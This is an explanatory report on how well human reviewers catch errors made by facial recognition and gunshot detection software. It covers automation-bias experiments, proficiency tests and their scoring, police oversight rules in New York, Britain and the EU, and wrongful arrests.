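Researchers gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper test with 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them showing the same person. They excluded 33 people who gave wrong answers on two easy pairs of celebrity photographs. One group saw only the faces. The others saw each pair labeled either "same person" or "different people". The researchers told some of these volunteers that the labels came from a computer, and others that they came from a human.

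In fact, half of these volunteers saw one label on each pair and the other half saw the opposite label, so the labels were right only half the time and gave no useful information.

| Label | Different-person pairs accepted | Same-person pairs accepted | D-prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 |
| No label | 19% | 70% | 1.39 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 |

A "same person" label made people more willing to accept both right and wrong matches. Their d-prime, a measure of how well they could tell faces apart, did not change significantly, so Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels affected only how readily people said yes. An earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann had suggested that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should have lowered d-prime. The estimates are imprecise enough that the "same person" label may have lowered it slightly,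 but the change in willingness is the clearer result.

Labels from a human had almost exactly the same effect as labels from a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone (18%) than a computer's (8%). Peer reviewers in a police unit know which face a colleague chose, so that choice may sway them too.

The difference of eight percentage points between the two labels may understate the pressure on a working reviewer, because the labels in the experiment were worthless, while people who use accurate software every day have good reason to trust it. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, volunteers trusted automation more after working with a simulated recognition system. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* that haste can also make people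 rely more on automation.

People usually score better when they go along with accurate software, but it is hard to know when to overrule it. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, found that people with an algorithm's help still did worse than the algorithm alone and often failed to correct its errors. In the trust study, people who did well with a simulated system tended to be already good at matching faces without it, which is another reason to test reviewers before giving them the job.

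#### Decisions or scores

An agency could show reviewers a similarity score instead of a simple "match". *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* compared the two with participants from the London area, using the real output of a modern system on a set of faces with few mismatches. People who saw only the system's decision quickly became more inclined to answer "match" and so missed more mismatches. They were also overconfident about pairs that scored close to the threshold. The bias was smaller and slower to appear in people who saw the score, and the researchers recommend always showing it.

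That advice suits a passport gate better than a police search. A reviewer can take a low score as a warning that a match is borderline, but the most dangerous false match on a candidate list is one with a high score. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a perpetrator's face with three candidates. The researchers had randomly assigned the candidates high, medium and low confidence scores. As the researchers had predicted, participants rated the candidate with the high score as looking most like the perpetrator.

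### Police images and working reviewers

Nearly all the faces in these experiments were clear enough for a passport or a police record. Merino and colleagues tested 100 untrained students and university employees on worse images. Each of the 320 pairs contained a sharp mugshot and one whose resolution the researchers had reduced. They measured resolution by the number of pixels between the pupils. Participants had 15 seconds to decide on each pair.

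| Pixels between the pupils | Correct | Average certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66% | 79% |
| 20 | 64% | 79% |
| 15 | 58% | 78% |
| 10 | 51% | 77% |
| 5 | 36% | 71% |

People's accuracy fell much faster than their certainty as resolution dropped. At 10 pixels they were right about half the time but felt almost as sure as they had at 30 pixels. The score of 36% is below chance, probably because "unsure" answers earned no credit. An algorithm judged at least 95% of these pairs correctly at every resolution except the lowest, where it did worse than the people.

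Reviewers may therefore be least able to catch the software's mistakes when working with a small face from a security camera. Real footage could be even harder, because the researchers began with well-lit, front-facing mugshots and changed only the resolution. But police reviewers can take longer than 15 seconds and may have several frames of the same person.

It is less clear how far results from untrained volunteers apply to police staff. Edakoth and colleagues think trained examiners would catch more false matches, and the passport examiners' skill at rejecting lookalikes supports this. But the ordinary passport officers were no better than the public, so investigators who have taken only a short course may make errors at rates similar to the volunteers'.

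Participants in all these tests also knew they were being tested, so the results may overstate accuracy at work, though volunteers with nothing at stake may have tried less hard than a police reviewer would. White and colleagues tested passport officers during their normal working day, but the officers knew it was a test, and half the lists contained a match, far more than in real passport checks. The researchers suggested that future studies might need to insert known matches into the lists staff check at work.

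## Proficiency tests now offered for facial comparison

A facial comparison unit can enter its staff in two established external tests. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) runs one every year through its Digital Imaging Working Group. Ideal Innovations, which sells the 16-hour course, developed the other, a commercial test that Collaborative Testing Services (CTS) now runs. Both use separate pairs of photographs, and the people who take them normally know they are being tested.

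### The ENFSI exercise

In a survey of 34 facial examiners from 16 countries, all of those in accredited units and 92% of the others reported annual testing by the ENFSI group. The survey went to members of that group and to trainees on a European course, so it probably overstates how common the test is.

The 2018 test had 20 pairs of photographs, 13 of the same person and seven of different people. The photographs were front-on and came from ordinary cameras, phones, webcams and photo booths. To imitate casework, the organisers sent some through WhatsApp and scanned others from paper. Participants answered on an 11-point scale, from −5 (extremely strong support for different people) through 0 (inconclusive) to +5 (extremely strong support for the same person). They had two months and could follow their own laboratory's procedures.

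Sixteen examiners answered alone, and 19 laboratories sent in joint answers. Researchers then gave the same pairs to 37 super-recognisers, ten open-source algorithms and 106 novices, most of them London police officers with no experience of comparing faces.

| Group | Number | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories, joint answers | 19 | 0.974 |
| Forensic examiners | 16 | 0.910 |
| Super-recognisers | 37 | 0.880 |
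| Algorithms | 10 | 0.876 |
| Novices | 106 | 0.762 |

The examiners, super-recognisers and algorithms did not differ significantly in accuracy. The laboratories were more accurate than every other group, probably because their teams had about three people on average. Averaging the separate answers of two or three examiners or super-recognisers gave accuracy similar to the laboratories'. A laboratory's score is therefore a poor measure of any one member's ability, and a weak examiner could go unnoticed in a good team.

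#### Confident mistakes

Examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the test, while super-recognisers reported an average of 1.1 hours. The two groups also used the scale differently. Ratings of +4 or +5 for two different people made up 31.8% of the super-recognisers' errors, and no examiner made this mistake. Examiners answered "inconclusive" 9.1% of the time, mostly on pairs that super-recognisers were more likely to get wrong. Super-recognisers gave that answer about twice in 740 judgements.

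The examiners' clean record could be partly luck. Together they judged different-source pairs only 112 times, and the 0.9% rate of confident false matches in the 2018 study of trained groups would produce about one such mistake in that many judgements. The evidence that the super-recognisers were reluctant to say "inconclusive" is much stronger. They also leaned towards answering "same person", and the seven who worked in a police unit leaned further than the civilians, so police work alone evidently doesn't make people cautious.

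The researchers nevertheless suggest using super-recognisers to screen the results of database searches and pass possible matches to examiners. Super-recognisers rarely miss the right person, and further investigation can often eliminate a false match quickly. Seven super-recognisers also scored 76% on the passport office's candidate lists, against 69% for its examiners, though the difference was not significant. But the plan depends on later checks being independent of the first opinion. Robert Williams was wrongfully arrested in Michigan after an investigation failed to eliminate a false match.

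#### Running a face comparison test blind

The ENFSI test, with its 20 unrelated pairs and 11-point answer form, doesn't look like casework, so a laboratory would struggle to disguise it as it stands. A mock case is easier to hide, and Dutot, Nordbjærg and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Facial Image Comparison*, describe one that three border and immigration agencies examined in 2023. Two examiners at each agency compared a reference photograph with two sets of questioned photographs, one showing the same person and the other somebody else.

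At one agency, the case manager entered the case as ordinary work without telling either examiner that it was a test. All six examiners were right about both sets and chose the same strength of opinion. Dutot and colleagues saw no difference between the blind agency and the other two, but the blind agency contributed only four decisions on moderately difficult images, far too few to reveal a difference. The agencies had only seven working days, and the case managers wanted more time so that a blind case could enter the queue at normal priority and arouse less suspicion than an urgent one.

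### The Ideal Innovations test

Ideal Innovations offered its test for $300, according to its product page, *Facial Identification Proficiency Test*. The company's *Facial Identification Proficiency Test No. 02-2021 Summary Report* (2021) covers a round that year in which 42 people compared 20 pairs of faces. Participants judge each pair on a five-point scale: strong support for a common source, support for a common source, inconclusive, support for exclusion, and exclusion. They also list the facial features they relied on.

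The company lets each agency decide whether to use the pairs for training, an open test or a blind test. But the pairs are on a website that only participants can enter, so a manager who wanted a blind test would have to copy them and build a believable case around them. The published results don't separate blind answers from open ones.

#### Reading the 2022 results

Ideal Innovations' *Facial Identification Proficiency Test No. 01-2022 Summary Report* (2022) gives an overall score of 96.53% for 31 participants, 19 of whom scored 100%. The detailed tables are less favorable. The following counts come from sorting all 620 answers by the answer key, which lists ten pairs of each kind, although the accompanying text says nine and eleven.

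| Answer | Same-source pairs | Different-source pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 279 | 276 | 555 |
| Inconclusive | 19 | 27 | 46 |
| Wrong | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| All answers | 310 | 310 | 620 |

The false positive rate is 7 in 310, or 2.3%, and the false negative rate is 12 in 310, or 3.9%. The company leaves inconclusive answers out of its scores. If they counted as incorrect, the overall score would fall to 89.5%.

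This rule also changes how individuals rank. Only ten of the 19 people who scored 100% answered all 20 pairs correctly. Another of the 19 got 14 right and called six inconclusive, and so ranked above someone with 19 right and one wrong. The pair that participants found hardest, with 12 inconclusive answers out of 31, is also reported as 100% correct.

The most worrying result, which the averages don't show, is that one participant made three of the seven false positives. This person reached a definite answer on only six of the ten different-source pairs and got half of those six wrong. The company gave the same person a score of 78.57%, which sounds mediocre but not alarming.

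#### A harder round in 2023

Ideal Innovations' *Facial Identification Proficiency Test No. 02-2023 Summary Report* (2023) shows that the next year's pairs included more deceptive lookalikes. Its tables give slightly different error counts, so the error rates below come from the table that lists every answer by pair.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 31 | 35 |
| Company's overall score | 96.5% | 91.3% |
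| Scored 100% | 19 | 6 |
| Answered all 20 correctly | 10 | 3 |
| False positive rate | 2.3% | 12.3% |
| False negative rate | 3.9% | 3.7% |

One pair of photographs of different people produced 16 of the 43 false positives. Another 14 participants rejected the pair and five were unsure. Much of the hair, jaw and outline of one face was covered, the known photograph was poor, and the eyes, eyebrows and mouths looked very similar. The test's makers believed the nose, eyes and facial lines were enough to tell the two people apart. Without this pair, the false positive rate would still have been 8.6%.

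Both the pairs and the participants changed, so the fivefold rise doesn't show that practitioners got worse. The company also gives everyone a new random number in each round, so outsiders can't track individuals from year to year.

CTS took over enrolment, hosting and reports for the 2024 round, while an Ideal Innovations specialist continued to run the technical side, according to Ideal Innovations' *I3 and CTS Announce Joint Project for Facial Identification Proficiency Testing*. EPTIS's *CTS Forensic Programs*, an entry last revised in June 2025 in a database of proficiency tests, lists the test as yearly. CTS's president said that the forensic community favours easy tests, so the difficulty of future rounds is worth checking.

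### Why easy pairs tell so little

In 2022, no participant gave a wrong answer on 12 of the 20 pairs. Under the company's scoring, those pairs did not separate better participants from worse ones, so the ranking depended on the other eight.

Item response theory models estimate people's ability and the difficulty of test items together. They include the Rasch model, which Luby and colleagues used on fingerprint data.

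Jeckeln, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Face Identification Proficiency Test Designed Using Item Response Theory*, applied the Rasch model to faces. The analysis starts with a table of who got which item right. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain those answers, placing both on one scale where 0 is the average ability. The model gives the chance that a particular person answers a particular item correctly:

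P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A person whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is higher for people with more ability and lower for people with less. Jeckeln and colleagues tested 197 students, whose abilities ranged from −1.53 to 1.29. By this formula, every student had a better than 50% chance on an item with a difficulty of −2.72. On another item, with a difficulty of 0.86, only students with abilities above 0.86 did.

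| Student | Ability | Easy item | Hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | −1.53 | 77% | 8% |
| Average | 0 | 94% | 30% |
| Strongest | 1.29 | 98% | 61% |

On a test of 20 items like the easy one, the average student would get full marks 28% of the time and the strongest student 70% of the time, so one perfect score would be weak evidence of which of them took the test. On 20 items like the hard one, the average student would get about 6 right on average and the strongest about 12, a difference that is much easier to see.

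The model can also be used to calculate how precisely a test measures someone's ability. Each item contributes information equal to p × (1 − p), where p is that person's chance of getting it right, so an item they are certain to get right contributes nothing. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 ÷ √(total information). For the average student, 20 of the easy items give a standard error of 0.93, about a third of the range between the weakest and strongest students, while 20 of the hard items give 0.49.

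The same table shows why a test score can't substitute for a casework error rate. The average student would be wrong on 6% of the easy items and 70% of the hard ones, so the error rate in casework could be almost anywhere between those figures, depending on the mix of images. Predicting that rate with the model would require difficulty estimates for images like those in real cases.

### A bank of items with known difficulty

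Jeckeln and colleagues, including three NIST researchers, built a 225-item test. Each item shows three photographs, two of one person and one of somebody else, and the participant picks the odd one out. In a test that uses pairs, someone who answers "different" whenever in doubt makes pairs of different people look easy and pairs of the same person look hard, whatever their real difficulty. The three-photograph design avoids this because participants never have to answer "same" or "different".

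The researchers used an older algorithm to find pairs of strangers who looked alike, then added a second photograph of one of them, choosing the one that looked least like the first. The algorithm got 14% of the items right, below the 33% expected from guessing. The students saw each set for 3.5 seconds and averaged 69%, with individual scores from 37% to 89%. The share of students who got an item right ranged from 17% to 97%.

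The difficulty of every item is known, so a tester can draw several equally hard tests from the bank. Scores on sets of 72 items had a correlation of 0.94 with scores on the full test. When 56 NIST employees took two sets of 75 items about a week apart, they averaged 67% on one set and 68% on the other. An agency could use such sets before and after a training course without showing anyone the same face twice.

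The bank isn't ready for certifying examiners. No examiner has taken it, and it is most precise for people slightly below the students' average, while examiners are likely to be well above it. The simple Rasch model also makes no allowance for guessing, so it can give the weakest student an 8% chance of getting a three-way choice right, when guessing alone would give 33%. Scores correlated at only 0.45 with results on the 20 hard pairs from the 2018 study, so skill at finding the odd one out is an imperfect guide to skill at judging pairs. The bank is free for research use.

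### Synthetic faces as test material

New test items need photographs of people whose identities are certain, and laboratories can't share real case images. Geradts (2026), of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, reports in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* that the ENFSI group has repeatedly run short of good material. Geradts tried making it with image generators. The main study tested face recognition software on images of 4,991 invented people, and a first pilot for human proficiency testing had 40 items.

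The tester creates the people in the pictures and so knows the true answer for each item. The tester can also choose their age, sex and ancestry and degrade the pictures to look like security camera stills, and no consent is needed. Fresh items keep participants from learning the test. For the pilot, Geradts used four recognition algorithms to select items and gave the two people in each different-source item matching attributes.

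In the pilot, some generated pictures contained readable text, accessories or visual glitches that could reveal the answer, and "twins" made by running the same description twice were not like real siblings. Geradts recommends choosing items with several algorithms, checking them automatically for text, having an expert inspect them, and comparing them with real pairs that resemble casework. A study with examiners is still to come, so nobody yet knows whether a score on synthetic faces predicts a score on real ones.

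In the larger study, one generator made people within some groups look too alike, a problem that would be harder to spot by inspecting one item at a time. Geradts had to discard 70% of the West African candidates as near-duplicates, against 26% of the Northern European ones. Unless a tester corrects for this, different-source pairs from some groups could be artificially hard, and reviewers might seem worse at comparing faces from those groups than they are. Same-source pairs could be too easy, because the generated pictures of one person showed little ageing or real change of expression.

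### What a pass certifies

The accreditation that suppliers advertise applies to the suppliers, not to the people they test. ANAB, a US accreditation body, approved Ideal Innovations in its *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17043:2010* (2023) as a provider of an annual facial identification test. Passing shows that a participant judged 20 pairs well on one occasion, provided they worked alone. The test is useful for finding serious weaknesses, such as those of the 2022 participant who was wrong on half of their definite answers about pairs showing different people.

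Identity Week's *Ideal Innovation secures ANAB accreditation for a facial ID test* reports that the company designed the test for reviewers who check candidate lists as well as for examiners. But the test uses only separate pairs of faces, so it can't measure how well a reviewer handles a whole list.

Among the seven pairs in the 2018 ENFSI test that showed different people, those that looked more alike to people tended to get lower similarity scores from the algorithms. Seven pairs are too few to be sure of the pattern, but a test maker who picks lookalikes by eye may miss the kind that a facial recognition search returns.

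Even when a test uses separate pairs, one round is too short to establish a person's false positive rate. Someone who wrongly accepts one stranger in ten would make no errors on ten different-source pairs 35% of the time. A reviewer would have to judge about 300 such pairs without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that their rate is below 1%, which would take 30 years at ten pairs a year.

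## Reviewer checks in police facial recognition units

Police forces could measure their reviewers' accuracy with known-answer tests, but the New York police department's policy and recent British audits deal mainly with procedure: who may run a search, who must approve a match, and what officers may do with the result.

### What New York requires

The NYPD gives investigators access to its facial recognition software only after mandatory training in the technology, the principles of comparing images and the use of the equipment. Its February 2026 policy sets no minimum length or pass mark for this training. It also doesn't require reviewers to take any test with known answers, open or blind.

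The policy relies on several people checking each match, but it does little to keep their judgements independent. It is inconsistent about whether the detective checks the candidate's background before or after peer review. The order matters because a peer reviewer who hears that the candidate has committed similar crimes may see more resemblance between the faces. The policy does not require anyone to withhold that information, or the first investigator's opinion, from the peer reviewer.

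An example with invented numbers shows how much a second reviewer's independence can matter. Suppose a unit runs 1,000 searches for people who aren't in the gallery, and the first reviewer wrongly accepts a face in 100 of them. A second reviewer who judges each of those faces independently and catches 80% of the errors leaves 20 false leads. If the second reviewer instead goes along with the first reviewer half the time and judges independently the other half, 60 remain. The procedure and the signatures on file would be the same in both cases.

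When reviewers disagree, the supervisor tells staff to keep investigating. Units could easily count these disagreements, and the count would give an early warning if peer reviewers almost never objected. It couldn't establish accuracy, though, because two reviewers can agree on the wrong face.

The department uses internal audits to look for misuse. Supervisors inspect areas with police computers at least once a shift, and internal affairs officers can request an audit of someone's computer activity. These checks might catch an officer looking up a neighbour, but they wouldn't catch an authorised, fully documented search in which the reviewer picked the wrong person.

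The NYPD also cites its human reviewers when responding to concerns about racial bias. It says that the algorithms have improved, that several people check every match, and that "any theoretical risks of facial recognition are effectively mitigated". The policy includes no evidence of how accurately the reviewers compare faces from different groups, which is needed to support the claim about them.

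The NYPD may once have had figures on accuracy. Amnesty International and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York campaign group, obtained more than 2,700 NYPD documents that they say show the department stopped tracking facial recognition accuracy in 2015 because the error rate was too high. Both groups want a ban on police use of the technology. The "error rate" could refer to the software, the reviewers or the two together.

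### What the city's investigators found

On 17 November 2026 the inspector general for the NYPD, part of the city's Department of Investigation, published a report on the NYPD's facial recognition policy. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the inspector general found that the NYPD largely complies with the city law requiring it to publish its surveillance policies, but also identified gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The NYPD said it was reviewing the findings.

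The NYPD's Intelligence Division runs its own searches, and about a third of them went ahead without the supervisor's review that the policy requires, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells face comparison software. The post puts the number of unreviewed searches at about 8,700, a third of the roughly 26,000 searches the NYPD ran in 2025. But the same post attributes those 26,000 searches to a different unit, the Facial Identification Section, while CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes them to the Intelligence Division. The figure of 8,700 is right only if the second attribution is, so the proportion is more reliable than the count.

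Skipping a required review is a serious lapse, but it doesn't show how many of the unreviewed matches were wrong, and most may have been correct. A supervisor who approved every match without looking would have had perfect records even though they caught no errors.

Investigators also reportedly searched with photographs of celebrities who looked like the suspect, usually because the real image was too poor to search with. A reviewer could carefully compare the celebrity with the candidates and still learn almost nothing about the suspect. A test made of ready-made pairs would miss this problem, but a mock case that began with a poor image might expose it, because the right response would be to reject the image.

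NYPD staff also made nearly 100 approved requests in 2025 for US Customs and Border Protection to search photographs outside the police gallery. The department has tightened its written rule on outside searches. Its 2023 policy, which the Legal Aid Society (2025) quotes in a letter of complaint, required approval from the Chief of Department, the Chief of Detectives "or" the deputy commissioner for intelligence. The 2026 version replaces "or" with "and". A bigger collection of photographs contains more convincing lookalikes, and neither version addresses this problem for reviewers.

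### England and Wales

In December 2025 the British government published laboratory tests that found bias in the algorithm of Cognitec software, which police use for searches after an incident. The government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* expresses confidence that police "training, processes and operational practices" protect the public from this bias. The government also asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to check.

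That response makes people the main protection against a known fault in the software. The inspectorate's report, published in November 2026, gives reasons to doubt that this protection is dependable. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post based on the Guardian's coverage, quotes the report's main findings. Some investigators didn't know that a search result is intelligence and not evidence. Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a possible match, and in a few cases officers relied on the result so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

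Inspectors also found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces in them, which makes a reliable match less likely.

These findings mostly concern the people who start a search or receive its result. Between those steps, according to POST, an operator verifies a match before passing it on. An investigator who treats leads as proof does more damage the more often the operator passes on a wrong match. Bot Mutiny's account gives no error rate for operators and mentions no requirement to test them, openly or blind, on searches with known answers.

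Kathryn Stone, the inspector who spoke for the report, called for a clearer legal framework and stronger national standards, and said that decisions must remain "subject to human judgment". A national standard could require forces to measure how well reviewers judge matches. Without that requirement, a force could comply by assigning any trained person to review them.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has audited five police forces. Their compliance was worse for searches after an incident than for live facial recognition, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. In its August 2026 report, the ICO calls for clear senior oversight of staff who use the technology, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*.

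Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Known-answer tests could give a force similar evidence about its operators, which it could also act on.

### The European two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act is stricter on paper. Under Article 14, nobody may act on an identification from a remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to people with those qualities.

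The Act doesn't specify how an organisation should establish competence, so a police force could try to meet the duty with a training certificate. EU or national law can also exempt police from the two-person rule where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

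Requiring two reviewers to agree also increases the number of correct matches that are missed. If each reviewer independently accepts 90% of correct matches, both will accept only 81%. A force that adds a second reviewer therefore needs to test for missed matches as well as false ones.

### Two wrongful arrests

#### Robert Williams

The police then made a separate mistake. They put Williams's photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the store's video. The contractor picked Williams. This repeated the analyst's comparison, with the same poor footage and no training, so the two could easily have made the same error, even though the choice looked like confirmation by a witness.

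Detroit has had three misidentification cases and has tightened its rules. Its police used facial recognition nine times in 2025, 91% less than in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Fewer searches mean fewer chances to accuse the wrong person, but they also give reviewers less practice. Nine real searches a year are far too few to measure a reviewer's accuracy, even if the police eventually learned the right answer to every one.

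#### Trevis Williams

In April 2025 the NYPD arrested Trevis Williams over a public lewdness incident in Manhattan. The man they wanted was about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. After a facial recognition search, police had shown the victim a set of photographs that included Williams's, and she picked it, as Amsterdam News' *Probe NYPD misuse of facial recognition Legal Aid urges inspector general* (2025) reports. Williams spent two days in jail.

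Williams's lawyer, Diane Akerman of the Legal Aid Society, told The Chief that the case continued even after the defence told prosecutors it had evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. The case was eventually dismissed.

The Legal Aid Society says that the Facial Identification Section found no match, and that a unit in the Intelligence Division supplied a match hours later. If that account is right, the first unit's result should have protected Williams, and asking a second unit removed that protection. Suppose each unit independently accepts a wrong face in 5% of searches for people who aren't in the gallery. A detective who can try both units and needs a match from only one will get a false match in almost 10% of those searches. Asking a second unit reduces false matches only if both units have to agree.

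#### What a reviewer test would have caught

| Failure | Would a reviewer test reveal it? |
|---|---|
| An analyst accepts a lookalike from a long list | Yes, if the test uses whole lists and poor images |
| One unit supplies a match after another finds none | Only if both units take the test and the tester also tracks repeat requests |
| Police ask someone who has seen only the video to confirm the match | No |
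| Police arrest a man eight inches taller than the suspect | No |
| Prosecutors continue despite evidence that he was elsewhere | No |

Most of these failures happened after the reviewer had finished. Better reviewers would still have helped, because neither man would have been in a line-up without the false match. Police also need separate checks on how officers use leads, since even a very good reviewer will sometimes be wrong.

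One wrongful arrest also can't establish that a particular reviewer was worse than average. Suppose half of New York's 26,000 searches in 2025 were for people who weren't in the gallery. A unit that wrongly accepted a face in 1% of those searches would have produced 130 false leads that year, and a unit that did so in 5% would have produced 650. Either unit could have had a notorious wrongful arrest, and only a test would show which one had the higher error rate.

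### Why case outcomes cannot supply the right answers

A police force can't reliably judge its reviewers by what happened to their leads instead of testing them. Whether a witness picks the same person, and whether the case ends in an arrest or a conviction, depends partly on the match itself.

A facial recognition search finds people who look like the offender, so if police put an innocent match in a line-up, that person is likely to resemble the offender more than the others do. In a 2026 experiment, students acting as witnesses picked the software's lookalike 20% of the time when the search used the largest gallery of photos, more than twice as often as with the smaller galleries. A witness's choice is therefore a weaker check on the software when the gallery is large.

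Suppose a unit produces 100 leads, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong, and police put the person identified by each lead in a line-up. If witnesses pick the offender half the time and an innocent lookalike 20% of the time, they will confirm 30 correct leads and 8 wrong ones. If the unit were scored by witness choices, it would appear to be right 38% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. About one in five of the confirmed leads would point to an innocent person.

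The NYPD says it has never arrested anyone solely because of a facial recognition result. Trevis Williams's arrest is consistent with that claim, since the victim had also picked his photograph. But she saw the photograph only because of the facial recognition search, so her choice was much weaker evidence than an independent fact, such as a phone record placing him at the scene.

Arrests have the same defect, because police arrest people partly because of the lead they are trying to evaluate. Convictions are better evidence, but a jury may rely on the same line-up, and an innocent defendant may plead guilty to avoid a longer sentence. Dismissals are ambiguous too, since prosecutors drop cases against guilty people when a witness stops cooperating.

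Outcomes also don't show when a reviewer has rejected the right person. The detective gets a negative report, there may be no arrest, and the file looks the same as one from a search in which the offender wasn't in the gallery. A reviewer who rejected every candidate would never cause a wrongful arrest, but would also never identify an offender.

Counting known wrongful arrests doesn't reveal the reviewers' error rate. The Legal Aid Society has reported seven in New York over five years that involved facial recognition. If the NYPD ran 26,000 searches in each of those years, that would be one for about every 18,600 searches. Treating this as an error rate would repeat the mistake of the FBI official who claimed one fingerprint error in 11 million, because it assumes that Legal Aid learned of every wrong match. The count also leaves out false leads that detectives dropped before arresting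 anyone, which are still reviewer errors.

Live facial recognition gives police faster feedback because an officer can check the identity of the person who triggered an alert on the spot. Police in Western Australia reported nine incorrect alerts and 122 arrests from a trial that scanned about 1.38 million faces, according to Bot Mutiny, though Civil Liberties Australia disputes how police calculated the error rate. A count of incorrect alerts also can't include wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert.

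## How the accuracy of gunshot alert reviewers has been measured

Gunshot alerts are harder for police to check than facial recognition leads, which they can compare with an alibi or a suspect's height. Officers who respond to a gunshot alert often find an empty street, which could mean that the reviewer mistook a firecracker for a gun or that the shooter has already driven off. SoundThinking, the maker of ShotSpotter, advertises an accuracy of 97%, but most of the evidence for and against that figure comes from police reports on real alerts, where nobody knows for certain what made the noise.

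### What reviewers listen for

The fullest public account of the review is a 19-page operations document written in 2021 by a former police officer who supervised one of the company's review centres. The company argued in court for more than a year that the document was a trade secret, but it became public through a Chicago murder case. Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* describes the document.

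Reviewers play the recording and look at a picture of the sound wave. They check whether the bangs have the rhythm of gunfire and whether the wave looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", presumably because a gunshot starts loud and fades fast. According to the New York City Comptroller, they also look at how many sensors picked up the sound, how well the pulses line up and where the sound came from. A convincing recording can override the other evidence. Another criterion is "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind".

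That last criterion helps only if reviewers' certainty is a good guide to their accuracy. In an earlier experiment, people who compared blurred faces felt 77% certain but were right about half the time. Robert Maher, who studies gunshot recordings at Montana State University, told the Associated Press that some recordings are just a series of pings and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

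Reviewers have to decide quickly to meet the company's 60-second target. Cook and Soliman (2024) report in *Evaluation of Durham's ShotSpotter Installation* that 93% of alerts in Durham, North Carolina, went out within 60 seconds of the first shot, and most took less than 45. The software uses some of that time, so the reviewer has less.

Reviewers also have no "inconclusive" option. The New York police asked the company to stop sending alerts marked "probable gunfire", and the document's section "Adopting a New York State of Mind" tells reviewers to choose between gunfire and non-gunfire. Experts who spoke to the Associated Press worried that this forced choice, together with the time limit, could push reviewers towards accepting doubtful sounds as gunfire. The demand for complete certainty should push them towards rejecting such sounds, and it is impossible to know which pressure is stronger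 without a test.

SoundThinking likes to hire former soldiers and police officers, who know guns, and musicians, who "tend to have a more developed ear". Trainees listen to hundreds of recordings of gunfire and may visit a rifle range. However, Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, reports that job advertisements asked for customer service skills and a year's professional experience, preferably in a call centre. Max also cites a company witness who testified in 2017 that new reviewers got two to six weeks of mentoring on the job. Fingerprint examiners train for one to two years and must then pass a competence test.

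In June 2022 the company stopped showing reviewers the software's confidence in its classification, saying it wanted them to focus on features "more highly correlated to accurate human-trained assessment". This was probably a good change, since people in the face experiments accepted more wrong matches when they saw a "same person" label. The company's explanation suggests that it has some internal measure of its reviewers' accuracy.

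### How often reviewers overrule the software

In 2021 the company told the Associated Press that its reviewers disagreed with the software about 10% of the time. But according to a letter to Chicago's city council that Max cites, reviewers rejected 94% of the sounds the software classified as gunfire in Chicago over eleven months of that year (648,332 of 691,392).

These figures can't both be the share of the software's gunfire classifications that reviewers reject. The 10% might be a share of all the sounds the software classifies, including the many it labels as something other than gunfire. The company did not answer when the Associated Press later asked whether the 10% figure was still correct.

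The 94% may be high because the company set the software to pass on anything that could be a gunshot and left the sorting to people, much as a facial recognition search returns many wrong faces to avoid missing the right one. A high rejection rate would then be normal. Max considers only two other explanations, that the software is very inaccurate or that the reviewers are spoiling its accurate work.

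It would also make the reviewers' accuracy extremely important. Reviewers in Chicago accepted 43,060 sounds. If they had a false positive rate of 2%, which would be excellent by the standards of the face tests, they would have accepted about 13,000 of roughly 660,000 sounds that were not gunfire. Around 30% of the alerts sent to the police would then have been false.

A reviewer can also issue an alert for a sound that the software dismissed. In 2020 Chicago police charged Michael Williams with murder over the shooting of a man in his car. The software had classified the noise as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The case shows how much can depend on one reviewer's decision, but not how often such decisions are wrong. This reviewer may have been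 right about the sound, since a man had been shot.

### Where the 97% comes from

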